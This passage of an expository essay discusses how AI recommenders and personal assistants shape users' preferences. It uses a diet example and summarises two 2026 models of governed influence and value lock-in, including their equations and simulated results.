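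The machine could then check at each step whether the person understood what was happening and was free to refuse. Suppose the app suggests anchovies to Ruth one month, then prawns, and much later chicken. It tells her that it is trying to widen her diet, and she agrees each time. After three years she orders lamb, which would have horrified her at the start. Every step passes the test, and perhaps the whole change is legitimate, since people often change their minds gradually. If we reject it because the earlier Ruth would have objected, we let her earlier values overrule anything she might later learn.

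We might do better to ask whether the app deceived Ruth, or waited until she was tired before suggesting the prawns. The answers don't depend on what she values at the time. Drawing the line therefore requires a standard that stays the same while Ruth changes, but it can be a rule about how to treat people that she needn't have held herself. A defender of lasting values can also object if her concern for animals survives under her new habits, because the app has then worked against something she still cares about.

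### Governing influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such standards into limits on what a machine may do. They don't consider influence bad, and they think it is unavoidable. People have several layers of preference, from passing wants to goals, commitments and abstract values, and all of these change. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct their preferences partly through the tools they use. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they want designers to govern a system's influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

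Their model resembles the one with Bob, but it separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and what the algorithm does from how the designers let it present things. Suppose the algorithm recommends lentils, but the designers put a large photograph of lamb at the top of every page. The model can in principle attribute Ruth's growing taste for lamb to the photograph rather than to the recommendation.

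The machine tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over the whole period, within constraints on how it may change her. Her preferences should remain coherent, she should endorse them on reflection, and her views should stay tied to the evidence. It should also stay within bounds that prevent manipulation, and it should leave her more capable of acting under uncertainty.

Coherence is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose Ruth would choose lamb 80% of the time if she followed only her cravings, but 10% of the time if she followed only her commitments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, is then about 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 1. The system adds up the conflict over time, possibly giving less weight to later conflict, and must keep the total below a set limit.

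The machine could eliminate this conflict by helping Ruth lose her craving or by persuading her to give up her commitment. Coherence alone doesn't favour either, and people with few principles would be the easiest to make coherent. Kanwal and Tran's formula for reflective endorsement uses the preferences a person has at the end of the period, so converted Bob would probably pass, for the same reason that final reward fails to protect him. Protection therefore depends mostly on the limits on manipulation and false belief, which are the limits people are most likely to disagree about. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch, and designers would still have to decide how much conflict or regret to tolerate.

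### When everyone has an assistant

The worries so far concern one person and one machine. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens if everyone has a personal AI assistant. It cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this change, which is the reverse of Bob's conversion.

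The model represents values as positions in a space. V is what a person values now, M is the assistant's model of what she values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in present social conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the positions change at each step as follows:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

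The learning rate λ (lambda) is how quickly the assistant updates M, its model of the person, and w is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings. α (alpha) measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards M, though Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength". Because M is an average of her past values, the assistant pulls her towards what she valued before.

If social conditions drift steadily in one direction, the person ends up trailing behind them by a fixed distance:

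lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × drift per step

In the default settings, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, which puts her 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull on her. If α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. A faster-learning assistant does less harm, leaving her only 24 steps behind when λ is 0.5 and α is 0.1.

She may not notice that she and the assistant are falling behind. People in the model use their assistants less when the assistants misunderstand them, but the misunderstanding, measured by the gap between V and M, depends only on the drift and λ. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, the gap is 0.02, and she keeps using the assistant 99.8% of the time however far behind they both fall. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in social conditions, people whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly,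 while those whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants.

If institutions follow what people value, people who change slowly will slow down institutions too. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people adapt to their surroundings, social conditions in the model change more slowly than they otherwise would: at half the speed if assistants have no pull, a third at the default settings, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

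In another result, two groups need opposite values, at +1 and −1, but strong enough social influence leaves both near 0, which suits neither. The assistants don't cause this, because conditions stay fixed in that calculation, so the assistants eventually catch up with their users and stop shifting their values.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, with steady drift, a stronger pull always makes a person and her assistant do worse overall. But they assume that the assistant affects her values only by pulling her towards her past. In their model, it can't tell her anything new or help her understand how the world has changed, so the best assistant in this calculation unsurprisingly has no influence. The equations and simulations show how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is with real assistants.

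The model also assumes that values persist to some extent, since each new V starts from the old one. If people instead formed their values anew from their surroundings at each step, only the assistant would retain their earlier values. Lock-in would still be possible, because an assistant with a good memory could keep returning someone to a value that would otherwise have disappeared. Ruth might want this if she has asked the app to remind her about pigs.

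To remedy this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant should weaken its pull when a person's values are far from E, and update its model of her faster. To do this, it would have to know which values her situation calls for. If Ruth moves to the cattle town, E might include eating beef, because that is how people there make friends. The assistant would then weaken its support for her vegetarianism just when her neighbours were pressing her hardest to give it up. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't prescribing what people should value, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity. But an assistant that followed their rule would treat Ruth's resistance as a failure to adapt.
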